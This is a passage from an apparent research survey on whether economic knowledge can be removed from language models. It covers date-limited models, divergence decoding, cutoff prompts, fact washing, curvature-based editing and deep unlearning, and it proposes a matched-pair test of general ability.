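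The amount of training text seems to matter much more than the cutoff date. In head-to-head comparisons of answers, the chat version of ChronoGPT with a 1999 cutoff won 12.6% of the time against Qwen-1.5-1.8B-Chat, a somewhat larger model trained on about 31 times as much text. The version with a 2024 cutoff won only 16.8% of the time, so the early cutoff accounts for little of the gap.

Kelly, Schwab and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models*, argue that models trained only on text from before a cutoff date seem to perform worse mostly because they lack scale. They trained a model with 4 billion parameters on a trillion tokens of web text in date order, saving a copy at the end of each year. It averaged 58.1 on seven tests of common sense and science, compared with 48.9 for ChronoGPT, 66.1 for LLaMA-7B and 69.2 for Gemma-3-4B. It nearly matched LLaMA-7B and Gemma-3-4B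 on PIQA but scored 54.4 on the easy ARC questions, compared with 72.1 for LLaMA-7B and 81.8 for Gemma-3-4B.

These results support the case for scale, but they can't show how missing knowledge affects performance. The version of the date-limited model that Kelly and colleagues tested was trained on text up to December 2024, whereas LLaMA-7B came out in early 2023. Ignorance of recent events therefore didn't cause the date-limited model's lower scores.

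### A model that stops in 1930

Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, used a much earlier cutoff. They trained talkie, a 13-billion-parameter model, on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931, including books, newspapers, patents, scientific journals and court decisions. For comparison, they trained a second model of the same design on modern web text, using the same amount of compute.

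The twin did better on average, but talkie performed similarly on basic language understanding and arithmetic and was weaker mainly on factual knowledge. Removing questions that nobody could have answered in 1930 roughly halved the difference. Levine and colleagues suspect that the rest comes from the mix of subjects and from scanning errors. In a separate experiment, models trained on machine-scanned old texts learned only 30% as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions of the same texts, and simple clean-up raised this to 70%. Much of talkie's remaining disadvantage may therefore have causes other than missing knowledge.

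The model talkie can even write very simple computer programs after seeing a few examples in the prompt. Given a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places forward in the alphabet, it wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus. It did far worse at programming than models trained on the web, and all its correct programs were either one line long or small changes to an example.

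The date filter let some later knowledge through. An earlier version with 7 billion parameters named Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and listed New Deal laws. The 13-billion-parameter version has some information about the United Nations and the division of Germany after the Second World War. Levine and colleagues had trained a classifier to catch anachronisms, but old documents can carry wrong dates or modern introductions and footnotes. Institutional knowledge got past a filter that only had to decide whether a text was written before 1931, so a filter that has to recognise economics in any text will probably let more through.

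Even if the filter had removed all later text, talkie would still have learned a great deal about economics. Its training text ends before the United States had federal deposit insurance, but court decisions and newspapers from before 1931 often describe bank failures, unpaid wages and disputed contracts.

### Divergence decoding

Training a new model for every date is expensive, and a modern model needs more text than is available from early periods. Merchant and Levy (2025), in *A Fast and Effective Solution to the Problem of Look-ahead Bias*, leave the large model unchanged and correct its output one token at a time. Their method, divergence decoding, fine-tunes one small model on the material to forget and another on material to keep, then uses the difference between the two to estimate how the unwanted knowledge affects each possible next token.

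A model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, and turns the scores into probabilities by taking the exponential of each and dividing by the total. Divergence decoding changes the scores to

new score = large model's score + α × (keep model's score − forget model's score),

where α sets the strength of the correction. Suppose the prompt asks at the end of 2015 which company Microsoft might buy next, and only three answers are possible, each a single token. The scores here are invented.

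| | LinkedIn | Salesforce | Twitter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large model's score | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Forget model's score | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Keep model's score | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Keep minus forget | −3 | 0 | 0 |
| Original probability | 84% | 11% | 4% |
| New score, α = 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| New probability, α = 1 | 21% | 58% | 21% |
| New score, α = 2 | −2 | 2 | 1 |
| New probability, α = 2 | 1% | 72% | 27% |

The small models' scores differ only for LinkedIn, so the correction lowers only LinkedIn's score. Salesforce remains about 2.7 times as likely as Twitter throughout. A second version of the method bans the k tokens that the forget model scores highest relative to the keep model. With k = 1, the probability of LinkedIn drops to zero, leaving Salesforce at 73% and Twitter at 27%.

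Merchant and Levy tested this on Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model, and used the 4-billion-parameter version for the small models. They started with 294 large American mergers since 2010 and kept the 41 that the large model recalled reliably but the small one did not. They split these into two sets and used each in turn as the forget set. In the prompt, they set the date to the end of the year before a deal and asked which companies the buyer might consider. With either version of divergence decoding, the model named the real target significantly less often.

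The correction did little damage to the model's other abilities, lowering its MMLU score from 77.9 to 77.6 with the scored version and to 75.1 with the ban. This also means the model kept its general knowledge of economics, since hundreds of MMLU questions depend on it. However, the choice of deals favoured the method. Merchant and Levy excluded mergers that the small model already knew, because fine-tuning on those would change its scores less. Those are presumably the most famous deals and the ones a forecaster would most need to remove from the model.

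The method is also sensitive to the format of the answer. If the large model is about to write a company's name after "1." but one small model predicts a ticker symbol there, the difference between the small models' scores reflects formatting as well as knowledge. To reduce this problem, Merchant and Levy trained the small models on questions and answers written by the large one. They warn that other users may need to tune the format again.

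Running the two small models adds about 30% to the compute needed for each token. Like Liu and colleagues' classifier, the correction leaves the knowledge in the large model's weights, so anyone with those weights can bypass the correction.

### Telling a model to ignore later events

The easiest method is to write in the prompt that the model's knowledge ends on a certain date. In *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (2025), a team from UC San Diego and SUNY Buffalo tested this on three large models. The instruction worked for about 82.5% of direct questions about later facts, and about 70% of the time for words whose meaning had changed, such as "TikTok".

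The success rate was 19.2% when the later event had changed the answer but the question did not ask about that event. For example, a model told that its knowledge ended in 2018 should say that the next Tokyo Olympics would take place in 2020, as planned. Models often answered 2021, the year they were held after Covid delayed them. Later knowledge could leak into economic forecasts in the same way. A model told that it is 2018 might predict heavy losses for airlines in 2020 but attribute them to fuel prices, so an analyst who checked its reasoning for anachronisms would find none.

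Models trained to reason at length did much better on these indirect questions. DeepSeek-R1 succeeded on about 71% of them, compared with about 14% for DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary model from the same company. But asking an ordinary model to reason can make it do worse. In *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested the indirect questions with a stricter measure, which required the model to choose the answer that was right for the earlier date. GPT-4o's success rate fell from 51% to 25% when they told it to think step by step. They suspect that the reasoning brings up later facts. Asking the model first to restate its cutoff and then to recall relevant facts with their dates raised the rate to 66%.

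These percentages depend heavily on the choice of questions. With the same basic prompt and the original, looser measure, GPT-4o succeeded on 57% of indirect questions in Asai and colleagues' study and 14% in the earlier one. Asai and colleagues kept only questions that every model answered correctly without a cutoff.

Even their best prompt was unreliable on direct questions. They asked Llama-3.3-70B whether each of 900 historical events had ever happened, with the cutoff set at or before the event. The model could date all of these events correctly. It answered "no" 72% of the time on average with a plain instruction and 90% with the best prompt. Gao and colleagues cite similar results for economic data, where models recalled past figures despite instructions to respect a cutoff date.

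### What a cutoff leaves in place

Experiments on share prices suggest that date-limited models keep general rules about how news affects companies. A model with a 2019 cutoff would have no data on the 318% rise in Kodak's shares, but it could still classify a large government loan to a struggling company as good news. Yan and colleagues had each DatedGPT rate the following year's headlines, then simulated buying the shares with good news and betting against those with bad. This produced a Sharpe ratio (the average return divided by its volatility) of 3.20. The ratio rose to 3.65 when they rated all the headlines with the 2024 version, whose training data could have included what happened next. He and colleagues, who used a different method to turn news into forecasts, obtained 4.80 from ChronoBERT models trained on no later text and 4.90 from Llama 3.1, a difference that was not statistically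 significant.

Yan and colleagues find a clear advantage for models that have seen the outcomes, while He and colleagues call the bias from later knowledge modest. Some of that advantage may not come from memory, since the later versions of DatedGPT also did better on tests such as HellaSwag. In both studies, though, models kept most of their forecasting ability after later facts were removed.

Date-limited models are therefore good evidence that a model can lose many particular economic facts and keep its general abilities. They provide almost no evidence about losing general rules, because text from any period explains what happens when goods become scarce or debtors fail to pay. The exceptions are rules that depend on institutions founded after the cutoff. For example, federal deposit insurance makes bank runs less likely. The training data of a properly filtered talkie would not mention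 this insurance, though the model might infer its effect from text about frightened depositors.

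## Do reasoning and language skills depend on this knowledge?

Models trained only on older text lack later economic facts but still contain basic knowledge, such as what shops are and why people sign contracts. Losing that knowledge too might harm language and reasoning much more, because ordinary sentences and reasoning tests rely on it. However, several groups have removed large numbers of facts from models, or kept facts out of them, with little effect on reasoning. Those facts were mostly specific, so these results may not apply to general rules or to the assumptions in everyday language.

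### What a reader has to know

The linguist Charles Fillmore argued in the 1970s that people understand a word like "buy" through a frame, a mental outline of a familiar kind of event. His commercial transaction frame has a buyer, a seller, goods and money, and verbs like "buy" and "sell" arrange them differently.

| Verb | Subject | Object | Optional additions |
|---|---|---|---|
| buy | buyer | goods | from the seller, for the money |
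| sell | seller | goods | to the buyer, for the money |
| pay | buyer | money | to the seller, for the goods |
| spend | buyer | money | on the goods |
| cost | goods | money | the buyer, as in "it cost Ann £40" |

A model could learn this table as grammar, without any idea of what money is for. Understanding ordinary text requires more. Someone who knew English grammar but had never heard of renting couldn't say what had gone wrong in the sentence "The tenants moved out in May, but Sam had already spent their deposit." The reader has to infer that Sam is the landlord. They also have to know that the tenants paid the deposit when they moved in, that it is still theirs while Sam holds it, and that Sam must return it when they leave unless they have damaged the place. The sentence uses "but" because Sam may now be unable to repay them.

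Searle's formula for institutional facts is "X counts as Y in context C". Under a tenancy agreement, £800 in Sam's bank account counts as a deposit, although nothing distinguishes it from the rest of the balance. This rule gives the tenants a right and Sam a duty, which explain what people do next. A model without the rule would be bad at predicting later text, such as an angry letter about the deposit, and knowledge of the physical world would not help.

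A model that lost its assumptions about institutions would almost certainly predict ordinary text less well. It would not necessarily get worse at logic, or at predicting text about unrelated subjects such as volcanoes.

### Reasoning tests with economics in them

Some reasoning tests also require this knowledge. In a sentence that the computer scientist Terry Winograd published in 1972, city councilmen refuse demonstrators a permit because "they feared violence". The test taker must say who "they" refers to. The answer is the councilmen, but if "feared" is replaced with "advocated", it becomes the demonstrators. Choosing correctly requires knowing that a council can stop a demonstration by withholding a permit, and that councils are supposed to keep order. A model that had lost this knowledge might still have to guess, even if it analysed the grammar perfectly.

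GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems, includes one about a woman whose ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest for $2 each, and the question is how much she makes. The answer is 9 × 2 = 18 dollars. The solver must know that the buyers' money goes to her, that the price applies to each egg, and that "makes" here means revenue, because the problem ignores the cost of feeding the ducks. If each egg weighed two ounces and the question asked for the total weight of those nine eggs, the arithmetic would be the same, but the solver would not need to know anything about commerce. A model that solved the weight problem and failed the sales problem would have lost economic knowledge but not arithmetic.

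### Fluent English from a small vocabulary

The clearest evidence that fluent language needs little specialist knowledge comes from very small models. *TinyStories* (2023) describes short stories that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote using only words that a typical three- or four-year-old understands. Models with fewer than 10 million parameters trained on these stories could write several paragraphs of consistent story with almost perfect grammar, while models of about 125 million parameters trained on ordinary text could rarely stay coherent for more than a few words.

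These models never saw text about bond markets or electricity grids, so they lacked most specific economic facts and explicit general rules. They probably still had the everyday assumptions. Small children know "buy" and "mine", and the models that wrote the stories had learned about ownership and promises, so the characters presumably behave accordingly. In Roland and colleagues' experiment on children's stories, a model trained on no stories labelled as about deadlines could still predict such stories fairly well. A model that can write stories is also much less capable than one that can reason about a contract.

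### Washing facts out of a model

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Large Scale Knowledge Washing*, tried to delete as many facts as possible from two older open models, GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, with 1.5 and 6 billion parameters. They edited the MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers, the parts of the network where researchers think most factual knowledge sits. Their method treats a weight matrix in such a layer as a memory that returns a value for each key:

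1. Give the model the start of an unwanted fact, such as "ChatGPT is developed by", and record the numbers that enter the matrix at the last token. These numbers are the key.
2. Find a change Δ to the matrix that alters its output as much as possible for the unwanted keys, K_w, but only slightly for the keys of ordinary text, K. In symbols, maximise ‖ΔK_w‖² while keeping ‖ΔK‖² ≤ β‖K‖².
3. Check which facts the model can still complete, and repeat in the next layer for those.

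Their largest collection held 332,036 facts from Wikipedia, of which GPT-2 XL could initially complete 26,896 and GPT-J 40,182. The table gives the percentage of those facts that each model could still complete, and its percentage scores on three tests.

| Model | Known facts | LAMBADA | HellaSwag | ARC, easy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, before | 100 | 51.2 | 50.9 | 51.1 |
| GPT-2 XL, after | 19.3 | 46.6 | 48.7 | 49.8 |
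| GPT-J, before | 100 | 68.3 | 66.3 | 62.3 |
| GPT-J, after | 13.9 | 65.7 | 64.5 | 59.5 |

GPT-J lost 86% of the facts, and its score on each test fell by two or three points. Running training backwards on the same facts left both models unusable.

LAMBADA and HellaSwag mostly test the prediction of ordinary text, and ARC depends on knowledge of school science, although Wang and colleagues describe them as tests of reasoning. They also tested GPT-J on GSM8K, where it solved 4.3% of the problems before washing and 3.8% after. The model had almost no mathematical reasoning to lose, so this result shows very little about whether reasoning depends on the removed knowledge. The experiment is better evidence that everyday language skills survive the loss of many facts.

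More thorough washing did more damage. On a smaller collection of facts, raising β from 0.1 to 0.5 lowered the share that GPT-2 XL retained from 43% to 2%, but it also lowered the model's average on the three tests from 50.6 to 38.5. The washed items were all particular facts in a fixed form of subject, relation and object, such as where a politician lived. A general rule such as "When a metal becomes scarce, its price goes up" does not fit that form.

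### Keeping facts outside the model

Another approach is to discourage the model from memorising facts during pretraining and let it look them up. Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, marked facts in Wikipedia text, moved them to a database and left them out of the loss. In their example, a sentence about Napoleon's birth, the date, the place and his mother's name go into the database, but the model still learns that people have mothers and birthplaces.

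*Co-LMLM* (Feldman, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) extended the method from Wikipedia to general web text. To look up a fact, the model produces a special token, and the numbers it computes at that token serve as the search query. The system inserts the best match from a store of up to 2.2 billion text snippets into the text, and the model continues writing.

They trained a model with 360 million parameters on 90 billion tokens of educational web pages, and an ordinary model of the same size for comparison. On TriviaQA, a general knowledge test, the ordinary model scored 18.6 and the model with the store scored 36.9. With the store disconnected, the score dropped to 9.2, so the model had memorised much less than the ordinary one. On five tests of common sense, everyday events and school science, the two models averaged 55.1 and 55.0. The gap was slightly larger for models trained only on Wikipedia,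 where the one with the store averaged 40.6 and the ordinary one 41.8.

These averages would be stronger evidence if the model had been tested without its store, but Feldman and colleagues report results without the store only for factual tests. Their model also kept some facts in its weights. Without the store, it correctly completed 33% of the statements in a test of simple facts, compared with 51% for the ordinary model.

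An annotating model marked the facts to be moved into the store. It was instructed to mark details that somebody might look up in a search engine, such as names, dates, numbers and definitions, and to skip anything too obvious or generic. A few general rules may have gone into the store as definitions, for example of a bond, but the instructions exclude obvious assumptions, such as that borrowers have to repay. Zhao and colleagues say that going beyond facts about named people, places and things remains a challenge, partly because it is unclear what form the stored knowledge should take.

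Some designs keep the removable knowledge inside the network. *Memorization Sinks* (2025) sets aside neurons that are active only for particular training texts, to absorb what is specific to those texts. Switching these neurons off removed more than half of the loss advantage of repeated texts over others. *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (2026) gives each source its own selection of such neurons, so that a developer can later remove a single Wikipedia article. Ordinary unlearning methods removed knowledge specific to an article and knowledge it shared with other articles at similar rates. *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (2026) places a lookup table for short sequences of words beside a network of 27 billion parameters, so separate storage is not confined to tiny models. But when a design sorts knowledge by source, anything that many sources share, including most general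 economic rules, stays in the main network.

### Separating recall from reasoning in the weights

Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, looked for the difference between memory and reasoning in a trained model. They measured curvature, which is how sharply the loss rises when the weights change in a given direction. A direction used for only one memorised passage has high curvature for that passage and hardly any for other text, so its average over many texts is low. A direction used for many texts has a higher average. Removing the directions with low average curvature should therefore remove memorised material and leave shared skills intact.

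They estimated the curvature of OLMo-2, an open model with 7 billion parameters, from about 20 million tokens. In three of its layers, they kept the highest-curvature directions that together made up 60% of the total curvature, and deleted the rest. They did not need a list of unwanted facts. The model could recite almost all of a set of memorised web passages word for word before the edit, but only 3.4% of them afterwards. The table gives the model's percentage scores on other tests. PopQA asks about facts, WinoGrande is a large collection of puzzles like Winograd's, and MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options per question.

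| Test | Before | After | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| True-or-false logic | 76.4 | 81.2 | 106 |
| WinoGrande | 77.2 | 75.5 | 98 |
| CommonsenseQA | 75.1 | 73.1 | 97 |
| MMLU-Pro, economics | 38.7 | 36.3 | 94 |
| TriviaQA | 78.0 | 64.8 | 83 |
| MMLU-Pro, business | 26.1 | 20.4 | 78 |
| PopQA | 80.7 | 59.8 | 74 |
| GSM8K | 67.5 | 44.7 | 66 |

Editing preserved logic and common sense but impaired recall of facts, and it impaired arithmetic most. In one GSM8K problem about sheep, the edited model produced the same chain of reasoning as the original, then added 20, 80 and 160 and got 220 instead of 260. Arithmetic is usually considered a form of reasoning, so this suggests that reasoning is not a single ability that the model either keeps or loses.

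The edit removed particular economic facts, especially rare ones, and mostly spared general rules. The model's ability to name the heads of companies fell by 78%, while its recall of common facts, such as a country's largest city, hardly changed. Its economics score fell by only about 2.5 points, or 21 questions out of 844. Its business score fell more, probably because many business questions involve calculation.

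If anything, the result suggests that economics questions depend on the same widely shared directions as logic and common sense, so it should not be taken as evidence that general economic rules are separate from reasoning. The method deletes what few texts use, and the rule about scarcity helps to predict a great many texts. If the directions are shared, removing the rules would damage the part of the model that this edit was designed to protect. A less worrying possibility is that economics exam questions reward careful reading and ruling out wrong answers, in which case a high score would be weak evidence about where the rules are stored.

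### Skills without any knowledge of the world

Models can also learn some skills from data with no subject matter. In *Procedural Pretraining*, Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) first trained models on the output of simple algorithms, such as balanced brackets, sorted lists and sequences with duplicates removed. In one experiment, a tiny model had to find the value for a given key among 30 key-value pairs. Its accuracy was about 10% without the abstract data and 98% after training on brackets. The structure of the data mattered, because shuffled sequences brought no benefit.

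The effect carried over to ordinary language. After training on only 2.1 million tokens of abstract data, a model needed 55% of the usual training text to reach the same loss on web text. The figure was 67% for computer code and 86% for written mathematics, with somewhat more abstract data. Models evidently learn some skills from ordinary text, such as copying and comparing, that they could learn from other data. A developer who filtered out economic text might use abstract data to replace some of the practice that text provided.

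This experiment did not remove any knowledge, though, since all of the models later trained on ordinary text and learned about shops and debts from it. Its results also complicate the fact-washing approach. For natural language, most of the benefit was in the MLP layers, which Wang and colleagues edited because they hold facts. Wang and colleagues found that changing these layers can affect performance on reasoning tests, so a developer cannot assume that they contain only facts.

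### From facts to rules and assumptions

Particular facts should be the easiest to remove, because a model can forget who runs a company without changing how it reads sentences that don't mention the company. General rules apply to more text, but most of that text is still about economics. The most encouraging comparison is Rathi and Radford's medical filtering, which removed a subject's general rules along with its facts and had no noticeable effect on performance in the humanities or social sciences. The direct evidence from economics is more mixed. Unlearning textbooks lowered scores in other exam subjects by a point or two on average with the better settings. In the GRACE experiments, unlearning economics papers did no broad harm, but unlearning books did.

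Assumptions in everyday language have no such boundary. The nearest experiment concerns social bias, which, like these assumptions, is spread over many texts and rarely stated outright. In *Disentangling Biased Knowledge from Reasoning in Large Language Models via Machine Unlearning*, Liu, Maharjan and colleagues (2025) say that removing biased knowledge without harming reasoning is difficult because the two are entangled. Their method updates only the parameters most responsible for the bias. It improved reasoning by 62.6% compared with existing methods, which is so large a difference that the older methods must have harmed reasoning considerably.

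Economic assumptions are probably harder to remove than bias. A reader can follow a story about a nurse without assuming that the nurse is a woman, but can't follow the story about Sam and the deposit without knowing that deposits go back to tenants. A model without such assumptions would most likely keep its grammar and still be able to apply rules stated in the prompt, but would misread a good deal of ordinary prose. Nobody has removed these assumptions from a model, so this prediction is untested.

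### A fair test of general ability

A test of general ability should not count successful removal as damage, as the full MMLU does by including economics questions. But leaving out every item that mentions money or work would hide any harm to ordinary reading, where harm is most likely. Matched pairs of items would avoid both problems. The two items in each pair would require the same skill, but only one would involve economics.

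| Skill | Without economics | With economics |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Nine eggs weigh two ounces each. What do they weigh together? | Nine eggs sell for $2 each. What does the seller take in? |
| Working out what "it" or "they" means | The ball broke the vase because it was fragile. | The council refused the marchers a permit because they feared violence. |
| Predicting what happens next | A glass slides off a table. | A tenant stops paying rent. |
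| Applying a stated rule | Whoever holds a red stone must stand up. Ana holds one. | Whoever holds a signed note must receive ten coins. Ana holds one. |

The drop on the left-hand items would measure general harm. The extra drop on the right-hand items would measure the loss of economic knowledge:

economic loss = drop on economic items − drop on matched items.

The experimenter should report each row separately, since the curvature edit shows that arithmetic can get much worse while logic improves. Both versions of an item should be equally hard for the unaltered model, or the difference between their scores will be misleading.

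Some of the economic items should appear again with the missing knowledge in the prompt, for example that a landlord must return a deposit. A model that fails the plain version and passes this one has lost the knowledge but can still reason with it. The curvature edit had this effect on facts. The model kept 93% to 99% of its score when the source was in the prompt, but 74% to 86% when it had to rely on memory.

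The test should also include free writing about subjects such as weather, illness and friendship, because a model can pass multiple-choice exams after losing most of its ability to converse. Human readers should grade the writing without knowing which model produced it. They should mark grammar and sense separately, because a story in which a character takes a loaf from a bakery without paying and nobody objects could be grammatical but make little sense.

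## Can a model work out the missing knowledge from what it keeps?

A model that has forgotten something can still answer correctly, without further training, by reasoning from what it has kept. How well this works depends on the kind of knowledge. A particular fact may follow from other facts, and a general rule may follow from arithmetic and what people want, but an arbitrary convention follows from none of these. For example, most Americans have to file their income tax returns by 15 April, while British taxpayers who file online have until 31 January. A model that had lost both dates could reason that a deadline must come after the tax year ends, but it would have to guess the day.

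### Routes to a removed fact

Suppose a developer wants a model to forget that firm A controls a port. The model also knows that A owns firm B and that B owns the port. Anyone who knows both of these facts can deduce the third, so the developer has to remove one of them as well. Either will do. But the model may know other routes to the same conclusion:

| Route | First fact | Second fact |
|---|---|---|
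| Ownership | A owns B | B owns the port |
| Lease | A owns C | C runs the port on a long lease |
| Staff | A employs Ms Lee | Ms Lee appoints the port's managers |

These routes share no facts, so the developer has to remove at least one fact from each, plus the target itself, for a total of at least four. If A owned C only through B, the ownership and lease routes would both begin with A's ownership of B, and removing that fact would cut both. In general, the smallest number of supporting facts whose removal cuts every route equals the largest number of routes that share no facts.

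The supporting facts may themselves follow from other facts. For example, a model could deduce that A owns B from knowing that A bought B in 2015 and never sold it. If each removed fact can be deduced in three separate ways, the number of facts to remove grows from 1 + 3 = 4 to 1 + 3 + 9 = 13, and to 40 at the next level.

Removing all economic knowledge is easier in one respect, because most of these facts are on the forget list anyway. The model could still work out a removed fact from facts it is supposed to keep, such as a description of the port's cranes that mentions A's name on the side.

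Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*, call a fact deeply unlearned when a given set of rules can no longer derive it from the facts the model still knows. They taught four models 400 family relationships and 300 biographical details about 100 invented people. One of their 48 rules, a simplification, was that if a woman's husband is a child's father, she is the child's mother. Deeply unlearning a single relationship could require removing more than ten facts.

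None of four unlearning methods, tested on 55 relationships one at a time, could remove 80% of a minimal set of supporting facts and still keep 80% of everything else. Gradient ascent on Llama-2-7B came closest, keeping 77%. Removing 80% is a lenient standard, because the target can still be deduced if a method removes only part of a minimal set and no other relevant facts.

### Counting related facts

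The study *Do LLMs Really Forget?* applied the idea to real facts in two open models, LLaMA3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. The procedure was:

1. From YAGO3-10, a collection of over a million facts built largely from Wikipedia and Wikidata, choose 200 that the model knows, and unlearn them.
2. Ask the unlearned model about related facts, following chains of up to three facts that lead from the subject of the removed fact to its object.
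3. Keep the facts it still affirms with reasonable confidence. The least certain answer that counts is an even split between "yes" and one alternative.
4. Show only these facts to a stronger model, GPT-o4-mini, which rates from 0 to 5 how surely the removed fact follows from them.

The forgetting score is the average of

(rating before unlearning − rating after) ÷ rating before.

A score of 1 means nobody could infer the fact any more, and 0 means unlearning made no difference. For comparison, the researchers calculated the score from the model's confidence in the target fact alone, which is closer to how most studies measure forgetting.

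Counting related facts lowered the score in all 40 combinations of model, method and settings, by at least 20% in 33 of them and by more than 30% in 27. Many of the largest percentages mean little because the method had hardly removed the target. One score fell by 74%, but only from 0.027 to 0.007. In the 12 runs that scored above 0.6 on the target alone, the fall ranged from 2% to 31%. The table shows four of these runs, with the share of answers about neighbouring facts that unlearning left unchanged. NegGrad+ combines gradient ascent on the targets with normal training on other facts.

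| Model and method | Target alone | With related facts | Neighbouring answers unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, NegGrad+ | 0.702 | 0.534 | 0.848 |
| LLaMA, NPO | 0.690 | 0.585 | 0.936 |
| LLaMA, SCRUB | 0.959 | 0.658 | 0.145 |
| Qwen, SCRUB | 0.963 | 0.941 | 0.607 |

The method in the last row changed about four in ten answers about neighbouring facts. Its apparent success in stopping the model from working out the missing facts probably came from damaging all the knowledge around them.

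In one example, Qwen or LLaMA was no longer highly confident after unlearning that B+H Architects created Brookfield Place in Toronto. It still retained the facts that the firm is known for Brookfield Office Properties and that Brookfield Office Properties owns Brookfield Place. The judge inferred the missing fact from these two. This is a good guess but not a certain one, since a company can own a building that another firm designed. Much economic knowledge would probably be recoverable in this way. For example, somebody who attends a company's board meetings and signs its major decisions may well be its chief executive.

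The judge might also have known the answer already. The researchers checked 50 of its explanations by hand and found that it had used only the facts it was given. But a stronger model did the reasoning, so the scores measure what an outsider could infer from the unlearned model's answers, not whether the unlearned model would make the same inference.

### Choosing which facts to remove

Removing every supporting fact would close the routes, at a high price. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* describes a cheaper approach, which gives each supporting fact a cost equal to the model's confidence in it and then finds the set with the lowest total cost that cuts every route. The researchers tested it on 100 relationships from the Harry Potter novels, choosing those with the most routes. In one model, Gemma 4 31B, each target had about 28 known routes on average. With a version of NPO that also trains on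 retained text, the results on that model were:

| Facts removed | Forgetting score | Neighbouring answers unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Targets only | 0.387 | 0.926 |
| Targets and all supporting facts found | 0.999 | 0.196 |
| Targets and the cheapest cut | 0.583 | 0.844 |

The least damaging cut spared most of the neighbouring facts, but the model could still deduce many of the targets. This is partly because the routes by which it can deduce them are hard to find. The search confirmed 1,376 routes on Gemma, about half as many as the researchers could find with a complete map of the characters' relationships. It would have confirmed only 828 without also checking the model's internal activations for names missing from its answers. Nobody has a complete map of who owns, employs and supplies whom, so a developer removing economic facts would presumably miss more routes.

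### Can the model do the reasoning itself?

Many models are bad at combining two facts unless they can write down the steps. In *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026) trained small models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people. The models correctly answered up to 97% of questions about single facts, such as a person's birthday or closest friend, but only about 1% of questions about the birthday of a person's closest friend. Adding training text that combined facts about some of the people raised the score on new questions about those people to as much as 76%, but the score for everyone else stayed at about 1%.

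The same failure occurs in larger models that learn invented facts by fine-tuning. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (Balesni, Korbak and Evans, 2024) found that models including GPT-4o recalled each fact perfectly but combined two of them no better than chance without writing out their reasoning.

Models do better with real facts from pretraining. Redwood Research's *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop* reports that Gemini 3 Pro, since superseded, correctly answered 60% of questions that required two facts and 34% of those that required three, again without written reasoning. The much older GPT-4 scored 9.7% and 3.9%. Success also depends on what links the facts. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2024), the best models combined facts successfully 80% of the time when the link was a country, but 5% when it was a year.

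Experiments on small models may therefore underestimate how much a large model could reconstruct. In *Physics of Language Models* (2026), 8-billion-parameter models trained on a trillion tokens got at best about half of some very simple two-step questions right, even though the prompt contained all the necessary facts. Guessing would have scored a third. Most of the filtering and unlearning experiments on other subjects used models of that size or smaller.

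Direct questions are also a poor test of what an unlearned model can work out. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared them with six kinds of indirect questions. NPO removed 72% of Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on direct questions, but only 31% on questions the model could answer by eliminating alternatives and 27% on questions that required reasoning backwards from a false consequence. RMU did the reverse, removing 22% on direct questions and 81% on elimination questions. The 81% drop may reflect damage to the model's reasoning as much as forgetting.

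In the port example, a model might fail to identify who controls the port, but succeed if it first writes down the company that owns the port and then that company's owner. A test of whether the knowledge was removed should therefore let the model reason in writing.

### Working out a general rule

Some economic rules need very little economics to derive. Suppose five people each want one sack of tin, and the most they would pay is $10, $8, $6, $4 and $2. With four sacks for sale, a price of $3 leaves four buyers and no unsold sacks. If only two sacks are for sale, four people still want them at $3, and those who would otherwise miss out bid more. The bidding stops when the price passes $6 and two buyers remain. Working this out takes arithmetic, the idea of exchange, and the knowledge that people want things and would rather pay less for them.

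*Unlearning as Ablation* (2025) proposes a way to test whether models can rediscover scientific results. It defines the "forget-closure" of a result as everything a model could use to rebuild it, including paraphrases, intermediate steps and chains of reasoning. For the rule about scarcity, that would include the fact that people prefer to pay less. A developer could hardly remove that fact and keep a model that understands people.

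Nobody seems to have published a test of whether a model can derive economic rules after losing them. In the nearest test, which concerns computer science, Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2026) used unlearning to remove 20 classic algorithms, one at a time, from three models with 4 to 12 billion parameters (*Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?*). They then set programming problems that called for the missing algorithm and gave each model 128 attempts, with feedback on its failures.

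For 9 of the 20 algorithms, no model succeeded without hints. The models reinvented Dijkstra's method for finding the shortest route through a network, with success rates of 9%, 56% and 88%. They never reinvented Strassen's fast method for multiplying matrices, although one succeeded 88% of the time when given a step-by-step explanation. Difficulty explains most of this pattern but not all of it, because the models also failed to find a well-known method for identifying the majority item in a list with a single counter, which is one of the easier algorithms in the set.

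These rates may overestimate how often models reinvent an algorithm, since unlearning can leave fragments of it behind. They may also be too low, because some failures may come from losing the algorithm's name as a cue. Preventing four unaltered models from writing the name lowered their success rate by 23 points on average. Economics would also be harder to reinvent because a model can't test an economic idea by running it, as it can with a program.

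### Hints left in the training text

A filtered model could also infer missing knowledge during training, from hints the filter missed. *Connecting the Dots* (2024) tested this kind of inference by fine-tuning GPT-3.5 on about 5,000 statements for each of five cities, identified only by code numbers. The statements gave distances and directions between the coded cities and known cities at least 2,000 kilometres away. The model was never told that "City 50337" was Paris, and it could not reason in writing. It named the coded cities correctly 56% of the time.

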